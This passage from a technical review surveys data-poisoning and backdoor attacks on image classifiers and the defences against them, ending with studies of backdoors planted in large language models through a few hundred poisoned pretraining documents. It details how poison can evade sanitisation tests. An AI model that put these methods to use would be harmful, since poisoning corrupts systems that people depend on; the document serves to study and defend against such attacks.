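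A nine-point drop from 0.33% poison would be surprisingly large, since nine times as much poison from TGDA lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by only 1.11 points. In the runs with all ten sets (2,000 synthetic images), accuracy recovered to nearly normal with both kinds of poison. If the images were reliably harmful, ten times as many should have done at least as much damage, unless the different labels cancel each other's effects.

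The figures also fit a simpler failure, in which the network misclassifies every image of one digit. Each digit makes up between 8.9% and 11.4% of the MNIST test set, so a network that failed this way and got 95.93% of the other images right would score between 85.0% and 87.4%, close to most of the reported results. This could also explain the sudden recoveries, because accuracy would jump by nine or ten points once the network learned the missing digit. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, but accuracy per digit would show whether it is right. They also don't report how many ReLU units stopped activating, so their explanation of the damage remains untested.

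Each condition was run with only one seed, which is a weak basis for any of these comparisons even though the seed was the same throughout. The network was also poorly trained, with a clean error of 4.07%. That is more than four times LeNet-5's error, and Grosse and colleagues' fully connected networks had less than 2%. Five passes are too few to distinguish lasting damage from slow learning, particularly because soft knockout on its own often only delays training. Li and colleagues acknowledge the single seed and the short training, and call the work a proof of concept.

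Four controls would separate the possible causes:

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Place 100 randomly chosen images first | Does the choice of images matter, or does any new order change the result as much? |
| Add 200 ordinary digits with one label | Do extra images of one digit cause the drop, whatever they look like? |
| Add 200 synthetic images made from normal weights | Does the harmful state contribute anything? |
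| Use leaky ReLU, which has a small slope below zero | Does the damage disappear when units can't go silent? |

Each condition needs at least ten random seeds and enough training passes for the clean network to converge. The poison fraction should also vary, since a real effect should change fairly smoothly with it. Testing a LeNet with ReLU units would then show whether the attacks work on a convolutional network.

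### Malicious loss code

An attacker who can edit the loss function needs no access to the data or the finished network. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, wrote loss code that copies each batch during training, adds a trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's labels. The code then returns a mixture of two losses:

$$\ell=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}.$$

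The attacker can't tune $\alpha$ in advance without seeing the data or the network, so the code calculates it during training, choosing the value that makes the combined gradient as short as possible. If the clean gradient has length 1, the backdoor gradient has length 3 and the two are at right angles, the combined gradient is shortest at $\alpha=0.9$. The task with the larger gradient gets less weight, so it can't dominate the combined gradient.

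Their test on small images used pairs of MNIST digits side by side, which a convolutional network had to read as a two-digit number. One trigger made the network output the sum of the digits and another their product, so it read 73 as 10 or 21. Its accuracy on clean images was 96.04% with the backdoors and 95.76% without them. It gave the correct sum for 95.17% of images with the first trigger and the correct product for 95.47% of those with the second. On ImageNet, a backdoor succeeded on 99% of triggered images and left ResNet-18's accuracy at 65.3%.

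Anyone who reads the code carefully can find this attack, but automated tests may miss it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular code libraries checked only the shape of the loss (the dimensions of the output), not its value. The attack also slows training and uses more memory, but a user would notice this only if they knew the normal figures for the same hardware and settings.

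### Updates in shared training

In federated learning, many participants train copies of one network on their own data and send only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server averages $K$ such updates:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\delta_i.$$

A participant who wants to move the shared weights by $d$ can send $Kd$, because averaging over $K$ participants divides each update by $K$. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) tests this on MNIST, where the shared network reached 98.54% accuracy without an attack. One malicious participant among ten tried to make the network classify 4s as 7s. The attack became effective only when the participant multiplied the update by at least ten.

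Such a large update can expose the attacker. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports a similar attack with ten participants on Fashion-MNIST. The malicious participant's network was much less accurate on ordinary images than the shared one, so a server that tested each update separately could have detected the attack. The paper also describes a version of the attack that is harder to detect.

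The damage depends heavily on how the data is divided among participants. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), ten honest participants each held the images of a single MNIST digit. Accuracy on 1s fell from 96.5% to 60.7% with one malicious participant and to 0.0% with two. Only one honest participant had any 1s, so two attackers outnumbered it.

A server can replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates, such as the median. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) reports that poisoned data had limited success against four such rules, while updates designed to defeat the rules raised the error substantially on MNIST and other datasets. But published attacks often assume that the attacker controls a large share of the participants. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026)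 gives the example of a server that picks 10 of 100 participants at random in each round. An attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four of the 10 are malicious.

### Hardware faults during training

In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) used simulated hardware faults to plant a backdoor in MNIST networks. During training, they forced some ReLU units in an early layer to output zero for half the images of a chosen digit, and the network learned to associate those zero outputs with that digit. After training, the attacker can trigger the backdoor without further faults by supplying an image that makes the same units output zero. For each faulted unit in the first layer, the image $x$ must satisfy $w\cdot x+b\le0$, and standard software can solve these inequalities. The resulting images looked like noisy icons rather than digits.

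Breier and colleagues trained 100 faulted versions of a fully connected network. Their clean accuracy was between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% for a normal one. They also tested a small convolutional network with five filters, using the digit 8 as the target. When they faulted the outputs of one filter, 8 of 12 attack images succeeded and clean accuracy stayed at 97%. When they faulted two filters, all 12 succeeded, but with three or more, the inequalities had no solution.

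The attacker has to know the label of each image as the processor handles it, cause faults at exactly the right moments and later recover some of the trained weights. The attack also requires a large number of faults, since faulting 25 units for half of the roughly 6,000 training images of one digit means suppressing about 75,000 outputs in every pass. Breier and colleagues point to remote methods that disturb a processor's voltage or memory, but didn't carry out the attack on real hardware. If the victim later retrains the network without faults, the weights change and the attacker's images stop working.

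## Checking for poison and limiting its effect

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data, even though the defender had first discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. A defender can also leave the poison in place and limit how much any one sample can change the result. On MNIST, this can guarantee correct answers for half the test digits even if an attacker adds about 500 images, but it lowers accuracy by several percentage points.

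The table lists the checks in the order a practitioner would normally run them, from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes and records of origin | Changes to a file after publication | Poison already in the published file |
| Label counts and duplicate searches | False labels in large numbers, altered copies of existing images | Clean-label poison, small numbers of replaced images |
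| Outlier tests on pixels, loss or features | Random noise, isolated false labels, many backdoors | Poison designed to pass the test |
| Tests of the trained network | Any attack that lowers clean accuracy, simple triggers | Errors on a single chosen image, complicated triggers |
| Training that limits each sample's influence | Nothing, but it reduces the damage | Large amounts of poison |

### Hashes and records of origin

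A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file, and altering one pixel changes the hash completely. Someone who downloads MNIST can compute the hash and compare it with the published one. An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash, so a careful publisher also adds a digital signature, which the attacker can't forge without the publisher's secret key.

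In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published guidance on AI data security that recommends hashes, signatures and records of where data came from. These measures protect data between collection and training. They don't help if someone poisoned an image before it was first signed, because a valid signature identifies the supplier but doesn't show whether the image is poisoned. Records of origin are more useful after another check has found some poison, because the defender can then remove everything else from the same source.

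Hashes are also little use to a customer who outsources training, because the customer's own copy of MNIST will match the published hash even if the cloud platform trains on a different copy. Attacks on the sample order, the starting weights or the hardware don't alter the data files, so hashing those files won't detect them. Hashing the training code as well would expose an edited loss function, if the customer has a trusted version of the code for comparison.

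### Labels and duplicates

Counting the labels in each class takes seconds and can reveal poison concentrated in one class. For example, adding 2,100 images labelled 8 to MNIST would raise the number of 8s by about a third. An attacker can avoid such a jump by spreading the false labels over all ten digits or by swapping labels between two classes.

Looking at a random sample of images works well against large amounts of visible poison. If someone added 2,100 poisoned images to MNIST, a reviewer who looked at 100 random images would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one of them. With 60 poisoned images, the chance would be about 10%.

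A search for near-duplicates can find poison that a random sample misses. Gu and colleagues made their backdoor samples by copying training digits, adding a bright pixel and changing the label. Each copy therefore differs from another training image by one pixel but has a different label, which rarely happens by accident. The search would fail if the attacker had replaced the originals with the copies. Adding poison harms clean accuracy less than replacing images does, but it can be easier to detect.

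A defender may want to know which training labels matter most for a particular test image. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, look for the smallest set of label changes that would allow some linear classifier to fit every training label and still misread the chosen image. In a set of pen-written digits, they found a 0 that could be read as a 4 after changing just two of thousands of labels, so a defender would check those two first. Two changes might not fool an actual victim, because ordinary training may still choose another classifier that reads the image as a 0.

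Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compute a lower bound. They split the dataset into parts, find the minimum for each part and add the results. Any set of changes that works on the whole dataset must also work within each part, so the true minimum can't be smaller than this sum.

A program can check labels too. Smutny (2025) trained a separate network for each MNIST digit to score how much an image resembles genuine examples of that digit. Most of the networks gave mislabelled images lower scores, but the one for 4s scored 1s and 9s higher than real 4s. The networks also detected every altered image once the alteration was strong enough. However, Smutny counted an image as altered if it scored below the average for clean images, so about half of the clean digits would fail too if their scores are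 spread evenly around that average.

### Outlier tests

An outlier test, also called data sanitisation, gives every training sample a score and discards the samples with the most unusual scores. Koh and colleagues tried five common versions:

- **Distance to the class average.** The test discards a 7 that is far from the average 7.
- **Distance between classes.** This test measures distance only along the line that joins the averages of two classes, and ignores variation in other directions.
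- **Loss.** The defender trains a model on all the data and discards the samples that it fits badly.
- **Main directions of variation.** The test finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and discards samples with a large component outside them.
- **Nearest neighbours.** The test discards a sample if its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away.

These tests detect random noise better than other kinds of poison. Salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of an MNIST digit's pixels turns about 30 black pixels white, and each moves the image further from its class average. Noise on ten pixels adds only about four white specks, which could pass for ordinary variation.

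The cutoff also limits how much poison a test can remove. If all 2,100 noisy digits in the 2018 LeNet experiment were 0s, they made up about a quarter or a third of that class. A test that discards 5% of each class would remove at most 300 to 400 of them, even if it ranked every noisy image as more suspicious than every clean one.

A loss test can find flipped labels early in training but miss them later. Early on, Baygorrea and Gomes's network still gave the correct digit for most mislabelled images, so those images would have had a high loss. By the end, it had memorised nearly all the false labels, and a loss test would have found almost none of them.

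### Outlier tests on a network's features

A backdoor trigger may cover just one of an image's 784 pixels, which barely changes the image's distance from other images. The trigger has a much larger effect inside the trained network, which has learned to rely on it. Two methods from 2018 therefore look for poison in the outputs of the last hidden layer, such as the 84 numbers from F6 in LeNet-5.

Activation clustering has five steps:

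1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's outputs for every training image.
3. Group the images by label and compress each list of outputs to a few numbers.
4. Split each group into two clusters of similar images.
5. Inspect any group in which one cluster is much smaller than the other, or in which the two are unusually far apart.

Suppose an attacker has added a white square to images of other digits and labelled them 0. The network classifies real 0s by their shape and the poisoned images by the square, so the two kinds form separate clusters. The method always produces two clusters, even in clean data, which is why the last step is needed.

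The poisoned images can form the larger cluster. When Khan and Abusaqer poisoned 20% of their MNIST training images with a backdoor, about two-thirds of the images labelled 0 were poisoned. A defender who automatically discarded the smaller cluster would have removed the real 0s and kept the poisoned images.

The other method, spectral signatures, scores each image instead of assigning it to a cluster. For each label, the defender subtracts the average output from each image's output and finds the direction in which the results vary most. An image's score is the square of its position along that direction. The defender discards the images with the highest scores and retrains the network.

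To see why this works, suppose the outputs of clean images have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, a share $\varepsilon$ of the group is poisoned, and the poison's average output is a distance $d$ from that of the clean images. The variance along the line between the two averages is then

$$\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2.$$

With $\sigma=1$, $d=10$ and 10% poison, this variance is 10, compared with 1 in every other direction, so the method finds the right direction. The average score is 82 for poisoned images and 2 for clean ones. With six poisoned images among 6,000, the variance is 1.1. Chance variation in another direction could easily exceed that, and the method would then rank the images by something unrelated to the poison. Spectral signatures are therefore better suited to backdoors with many poisoned samples than to attacks with only a few.

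A different feature test may catch Shafahi and colleagues' clean-label poison, in which a picture of a 7, labelled as a 7, produces nearly the same outputs in the last hidden layer as a chosen 1. Its nearest neighbours in that layer are then mostly 1s. A defender can discard images whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, although this will also remove some untidy but genuine digits.

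### Poison that passes the tests

Koh and colleagues designed poison that could pass all five of their tests, partly by putting many poisoned samples in nearly the same place. A cluster of ten samples passes the nearest-neighbour test, however far it is from the rest of the data, because every member has close neighbours. Clustering also tends to make the model fit those samples more closely, which lowers their loss, and it makes their direction one of the main directions of variation in the data.

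They proved that clustering the poisoned samples needn't weaken the attack. For a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, if the region the test permits is convex and fixed, two distinct poisoned samples, one per class, can have the same effect as any larger collection. The attacker repeats each of them as often as necessary. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

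The other idea is a way to get past tests based on class averages, which 3% poison can't move very far. The attacker works out how far from the average a sample may be and searches for the most harmful poison within that distance. The fastest version starts from a chosen set of bad weights, as Gradient Canceling does, but uses only samples that would pass the tests. It took 27 seconds to raise the spam filter's error to 17%, while an attack that repeatedly estimated the effect of retraining took 286 minutes.

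Koh and colleagues also raised the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29% with 3% poison. Older attacks that were not designed to get past the defender's tests had little effect when the defender used those tests. A defence evaluated only against such attacks may therefore look much stronger than it is.

Koh and colleagues give their attacker considerable advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They attacked linear classifiers, mostly with two classes. They concentrated their fastest attack on text because earlier work had already given some guarantees for telling 1s from 7s in MNIST. Their results show that data can pass an outlier test and still be unsafe, but not how much accuracy LeNet would lose.

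One defense is to look for samples that are too close together. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack that makes poison by blending real images of one class and giving the blends another class's label. The blends end up close to each other and to the average of the class they came from. One of the paper's tests flags any sample whose average distance to the nearest tenth of the dataset is unusually small. It identified all the poison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without flagging any clean images.

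That test is the reverse of the nearest-neighbour test that Koh and colleagues defeated, and it might also detect their clusters. But Gulciftci and Gursoy developed it for one attack, which wasn't designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about both tests could space the poison about as widely as ordinary samples. The test might also flag genuine 1s, which vary less than most other digits.

### Testing the trained network

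Tests of the finished network are the only ones in the table that can catch attacks on the sample order or starting weights, because they measure the damage whatever its cause. The obvious measures are clean accuracy and the error on each digit. A network with a backdoor usually does well on both, so the defender also has to look for triggers.

Trigger reconstruction asks how small a pattern would make the network give the same answer for every image. For each digit $t$, the defender searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (use the pattern). The search minimises

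$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_j m_j,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term pushes the network towards the answer $t$ for all the images, and the second keeps the mask small. Turning every digit into a 0 normally requires changing many pixels, but a backdoor makes a few pixels sufficient.

Suppose the ten searches on a LeNet give masks with total sizes of 4, 34, 36, 38, 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50 pixels. The median is 41, and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying this distance by 1.48 gives 7.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest mask is 37 pixels below the median, which is five times 7.4 and well beyond the usual cutoff of two times. The defender can then add the reconstructed trigger to correctly labelled images and retrain the network to ignore it.

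The method is weaker if the trigger affects only some digits. In one BadNets attack, a trigger turned each digit into the next, so no single small pattern made the network give the same answer for every digit. Searching separately for each of the 90 pairs of original and target digits could still find the trigger, but would take nine times as much computation. If the trigger covers the whole image, like the noisy icons in Breier and colleagues' hardware attack, there is no small mask for the defender to find.

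Another option is to screen inputs once the network is in use. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, trained an MNIST network with a hidden response to 4s in printed fonts, then built a filter that rejected images unlike handwritten digits. It caught 99.8% of the triggers but also rejected 12.2% of ordinary digits. If one image in 1,000 carried a trigger, the filter would reject about 120 harmless digits for every trigger it caught. They also tried passing each image through a network trained to reproduce only handwritten digits. This stopped 90.2% of the triggers but lowered accuracy by about two points. Printed digits differ from handwriting in every stroke, so neither result is good evidence of how well these defenses would work against a one-pixel trigger.

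### Limiting each sample's influence

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, argue that a general defence shouldn't depend on recognising poison. They added 100 poisoned images, each a dress with a coat blended in, to a set of 10,800 clothing images and found that the poison produced larger gradients than the clean images. The difference was greater when a trained network was retrained on the poison, because the network already fitted the clean images and their gradients were small.

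Their defence shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ and adds random noise to the update. With $B$ images in a batch and $g_i$ the gradient for image $i$, the rule is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left[\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\text{noise}\right].$$

For the 7 relabelled as a 1 in the opening example, the last layer's gradient is about twelve times as long with the false label as with the correct one. If the limit $C$ is twice the length of the correct gradient, the mislabelled image can count as much as two correctly labelled ones instead of twelve. The limit also slows learning from correctly labelled digits that the network misclassifies, and the added noise can lower accuracy further.

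Hong and colleagues report that this defence halved the damage from random label flips and stopped a targeted attack that used one poisoned image. Attacks that used several poisoned images needed more of them to succeed. The defence did little against the strongest indiscriminate attack they tried, which they consider unrealistic.

Another common way to restrain a model is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. However, Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty sometimes made their attacks more effective, because a model that can't fit a few poisoned samples separately has to shift its overall decision boundary to accommodate them.

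### A vote among separately trained networks

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a guarantee that holds for any form of poison. They divide the training set into $k$ parts, train a network on each part and combine the networks' predictions by vote. Each image belongs to exactly one part, so adding or removing an image can change at most one vote.

The image itself has to determine its part, or one added image could shift all the others into new parts. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder. They also sort the images within each part before training and fix the random seed, so that the same images always produce the same network. (The guarantee depends on this, and a fixed seed alone may not ensure it, because of rounding on graphics processors.)

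Suppose $n_c$ networks vote for the winning digit $c$ and $n_{c'}$ vote for another digit $c'$. The answer can't change as long as the number of added and removed images is at most

$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if $c'$ is the smaller digit and 0 otherwise, because the smaller digit wins a tie. The formula divides by two because one change can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up. If 800 networks vote for 7 and 300 for 1, the certificate is 249. After 249 changes, the result is at worst 551 to 549, but 250 changes could produce a tie, which 1 would win.

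The defender can compute the certificate from data that may already contain poison. If the certificate is 249 and the attacker added at most 249 images, a vote trained on the original data would have given the same answer. This also holds for test images that carry a trigger.

The table gives the MNIST results. The last column shows how many changes can be made to the training data with half the test digits still guaranteed a correct answer. A change is an added or removed image in the first two rows and a flipped label in the others.

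| Attack covered | Networks | Training images per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered for half the digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Any | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Label flips | 1,200 | 50 labelled | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| Label flips | 3,000 | 20 labelled | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |

The vote is far more accurate than the individual networks because their mistakes are spread over different digits. It is still 3 to 6 points less accurate than LeNet-5. With 3,000 networks, the guarantee covers poison equal to 0.85% of the training set, but the defense lowers accuracy about as much as Gradient Canceling did with 3% poison against an undefended network. Someone who cares mainly about average accuracy might reasonably do without the defense. It makes more sense for protecting individual answers,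 since the guarantee holds even if the attacker aims the full 0.85% at one test image.

The version for label flips assumes that the images are trustworthy. Every network can then learn features from all 60,000 images without their labels, and needs its own 20 or 50 labels only to match those features to digits. A specialised form of this method for telling 1s from 7s kept 95.5% accuracy against any 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. That is nearly 46% of the labels, close to the 50% limit beyond which most labels would be false.

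### Covering 2,100 poisoned digits

A certificate is largest when all $k$ networks agree, and it can't exceed $k/2$. Covering the 2,100 noisy digits that Khalid and colleagues added to MNIST would therefore take at least 4,200 networks, each trained on about 14 images. The other digits would need 4,201 networks, because only 0s win every tie.

Replacing an image counts as one removal and one addition, because the old and new versions can belong to different parts. Replacing 2,100 digits therefore makes 4,200 changes, and guarding against them requires at least 8,400 networks with about seven images each. Replacement is again harder to guard against than addition, but here by a factor of two, whereas the expected difference in clean accuracy is small.

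Both figures assume a unanimous vote, which is unrealistic. Networks trained on 20 digits were right only half the time, and those trained on seven or 14 would do worse. With 3,000 networks, the typical certificate was 509, about a third of the 1,500 maximum. This method can't give a useful guarantee against 2,100 poisoned MNIST digits unless the networks can learn from far fewer examples.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker spreads the poison as harmfully as possible, which is easy when the rule for dividing the images is public. The attacker can move an image to the next part by making one pixel slightly brighter. If 2,100 added digits fell at random among 4,200 parts, about 61% of the networks would receive no poison. In practice, the vote might therefore still give correct answers under the 2018 attack, even though no certificate would cover the attack.

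### Improving the guarantee

*Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* proposes dividing the data into smaller parts and combining copies of them into larger, overlapping training sets. Each network then trains on more images than it would if the sets were separate, but one poisoned image can affect several networks.

There may not be much room to improve on voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least $n$ clean samples to learn, a training set of $N$ samples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to $N/n$. For example, if a network needed 50 digits, 60,000 would make 1,200 such sets, and a unanimous vote of networks trained on them could withstand about 600 changes. If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided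 that its networks learn from as few samples as possible, and better guarantees would have to come mainly from networks that need less data.

More recent work extends voting to defend against altered pixels. Each network uses a separate set of pixels from every image, so changing one pixel position affects only one vote, whether the change is in the training data or the test image. However, each network then has to recognise a digit from a fraction of its pixels.

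Other methods train a single network and calculate a range for each weight that contains its value under every possible choice of poison. Shortening the gradients helps because it limits how far each poisoned sample can move the weights in one update. But the ranges generally widen with every update, so it is difficult to get a useful guarantee for training as long as LeNet-5's, which used 1.2 million updates.

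### The 2018 proposals for outsourced training

Khalid and colleagues list three defences against a cloud platform or supplier that manipulates the training data: encryption, training the same network on several platforms, and further training by the customer.

Encryption stops outsiders from reading the data on its way to the platform. It doesn't by itself prevent changes, so the customer also needs a signature or a similar check. An ordinary training program must decrypt the images before using them, and a dishonest platform can alter them at that point. Training directly on encrypted data hides the images from the platform but takes much more computation. Encryption also can't remove poison that was in the dataset from the start.

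Training on several platforms addresses the threat better. If three platforms each train on all 60,000 digits and the customer takes a majority vote, one dishonest platform controls only one of the three votes. This works like Levine and Feizi's method but doesn't reduce each network's training data, so it shouldn't lower accuracy. Using three platforms triples the cost, and the vote fails if two of them cooperate or if all three receive the same poisoned dataset. Repeating only selected stretches of training, as Jia, Wyllie and colleagues do, can reduce the cost.

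There is some evidence from MNIST that further training by the customer helps. When Liu and colleagues retrained their network on legitimate digits, the share of triggers that worked fell from over 99% to under 6%. Accuracy also fell, from 98% to 96%, which is about 200 extra errors on the full test set and more than TGDA caused with 3% poison. The backdoor in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network partly survived retraining, though they updated only the fully connected layers. A customer who tries this should retrain every layer and needs enough trustworthy data to do so. With that much data, training LeNet from scratch would be simpler and would discard the supplier's weights.

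## From LeNet and MNIST to larger networks

In 2025 researchers planted backdoors in language models with up to 13 billion weights, about 200,000 times as many as LeNet-5 has. Like poisoned MNIST networks, the models behaved normally unless the trigger appeared. The number of poisoned samples the researchers needed hardly changed with the size of the training set, whereas most experiments on digits measure poison as a fraction of the training set.

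### How MNIST differs from other data

MNIST's classes are unusually easy to separate. Even logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes, gets 92% of the digits right. Suya and colleagues' analysis of linear classifiers suggests that indiscriminate poisoning is less effective on such data. TGDA did about five times as much damage on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST.

Many MNIST digits also closely resemble one another. Levine and Feizi's networks scored 77% after training on only 50 images each, so the full 60,000 must contain much repetition, which helps correct labels outweigh false ones. Three hundred false labels in one class would affect 5% of the training images for an MNIST digit, but 60% of the 500 images in a TinyImageNet class.

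Damage from poisoning is harder to detect when a network is very accurate. Suppose poisoning raises a network's error by a fifth, and that the results with and without poisoning are independent. On MNIST, an error of 0.95% becomes 1.14%, a rise of 1.3 standard errors. On CIFAR-10, which has a test set of the same size, an error of 5% becomes 6%, a rise of 3.1 standard errors.

The size of an accuracy drop on MNIST is therefore a poor predictor of the drop on other data, but the direction of an effect often carries over. When Khalid and colleagues compared replacing images with adding them, the difference had the same direction on traffic signs as on MNIST. The contrast between random and designed poison also holds for much larger networks. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that these networks tolerate a lot of random label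 noise, while tiny amounts of designed poison can cause targeted errors.

### 250 documents

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, mostly uses text from the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned data pretraining can tolerate. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

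They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. With three seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

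The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on this share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model as effectively as the smallest.

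The number of poisoned documents needed could still rise by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models without showing up in the final results, since 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. Any increase is probably smaller, because the backdoors appeared after similar numbers of poisoned documents at every size.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, this time with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. The model needed more poisoned samples when many fell in the same batch, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates.

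The pattern also held in fine-tuning when the researchers increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The formula they fitted for one model with 8 billion weights implies that 80% success takes about 30 poisoned samples in the smaller set and 34 in the larger. They warn that other formulas could fit the results equally well.

These results are limited because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and no model had more than 13 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the study doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex attack, such as stealing data. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor, and fine-tuning the model to answer in English reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

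### Why clean data dilutes some poison

The near-constant count seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that larger training sets are harder to poison indiscriminately. The difference may arise because clean data contradict poison on ordinary inputs but contain no information about a rare trigger.

Suppose a model predicts $a+bz$, where $z$ is 1 if the input carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is always 1. The training set has $N$ clean samples, none with the trigger, and the attacker adds $k$ samples labelled −1. If the poisoned samples look like ordinary inputs, training minimises

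$$\tfrac N2(a-1)^2+\tfrac k2(a+1)^2,\quad\text{which gives}\quad a=\frac{N-k}{N+k}.$$

Adding clean data moves $a$ back towards 1. If the poisoned samples carry the trigger, training instead minimises

$$\tfrac N2(a-1)^2+\tfrac k2(a+b+1)^2,\quad\text{which gives}\quad a=1,\; b=-2.$$

The model is then right on every ordinary input and wrong on every triggered one, however large $N$ is.

Training must also run long enough to reach these weights, and only poisoned samples change $b$. Suppose the model learns from one sample at a time and the clean samples keep $a$ at 1. After $m$ poisoned samples,

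$$b=-2\big(1-(1-\eta)^m\big).$$

The prediction for a triggered input turns negative once $b$ falls below −1. With a learning rate of 0.05, this takes 14 poisoned samples, whether there are a thousand clean ones or a billion.

The two-weight model also predicts that a lower learning rate will require more poison. Souly and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. This 4.5-fold increase is much smaller than the roughly sixteenfold increase the two-weight model predicts.

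If the explanation is correct, general damage should depend on the share of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found such a relationship by corrupting part of the pretraining text and measuring perplexity on clean text. With a share $\varepsilon$ of the text corrupted, perplexity rose by a proportion of approximately

$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{\alpha}.$$

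In the two-weight model, ordinary-looking poison raises the clean loss by $2\varepsilon^2$, so halving the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ cuts the increase to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved that an exponent of 2 is typical when the loss is smooth and training ends at a well-defined optimum. The exponent they measured in real language models wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time, so the simple calculation doesn't describe those models exactly.

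For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share of the training data. *SilentCall* (2026) supports this with 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. With too little clean data, the model also misbehaved without the trigger, so the backdoor did not stay hidden. The two-weight model has the same weakness, since each poisoned sample lowers $a$ as well as $b$ and only clean samples raise $a$ again.

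The number of poisoned samples an attack needs varies greatly between experiments. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 to reach 80% success when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Even if adding clean data doesn't change the number needed in one team's experiments, that number may not apply to another model or behaviour.

The explanation also doesn't fully account for Lu and colleagues' result, because their attacks became weaker even though the poison fraction stayed the same, while in the two-weight model the damage would not have changed. Small training sets probably helped those attacks by leaving some combinations of weights poorly determined. More clean data determines most of these combinations, but it doesn't determine how the network responds to a trigger that never appears in the clean data.

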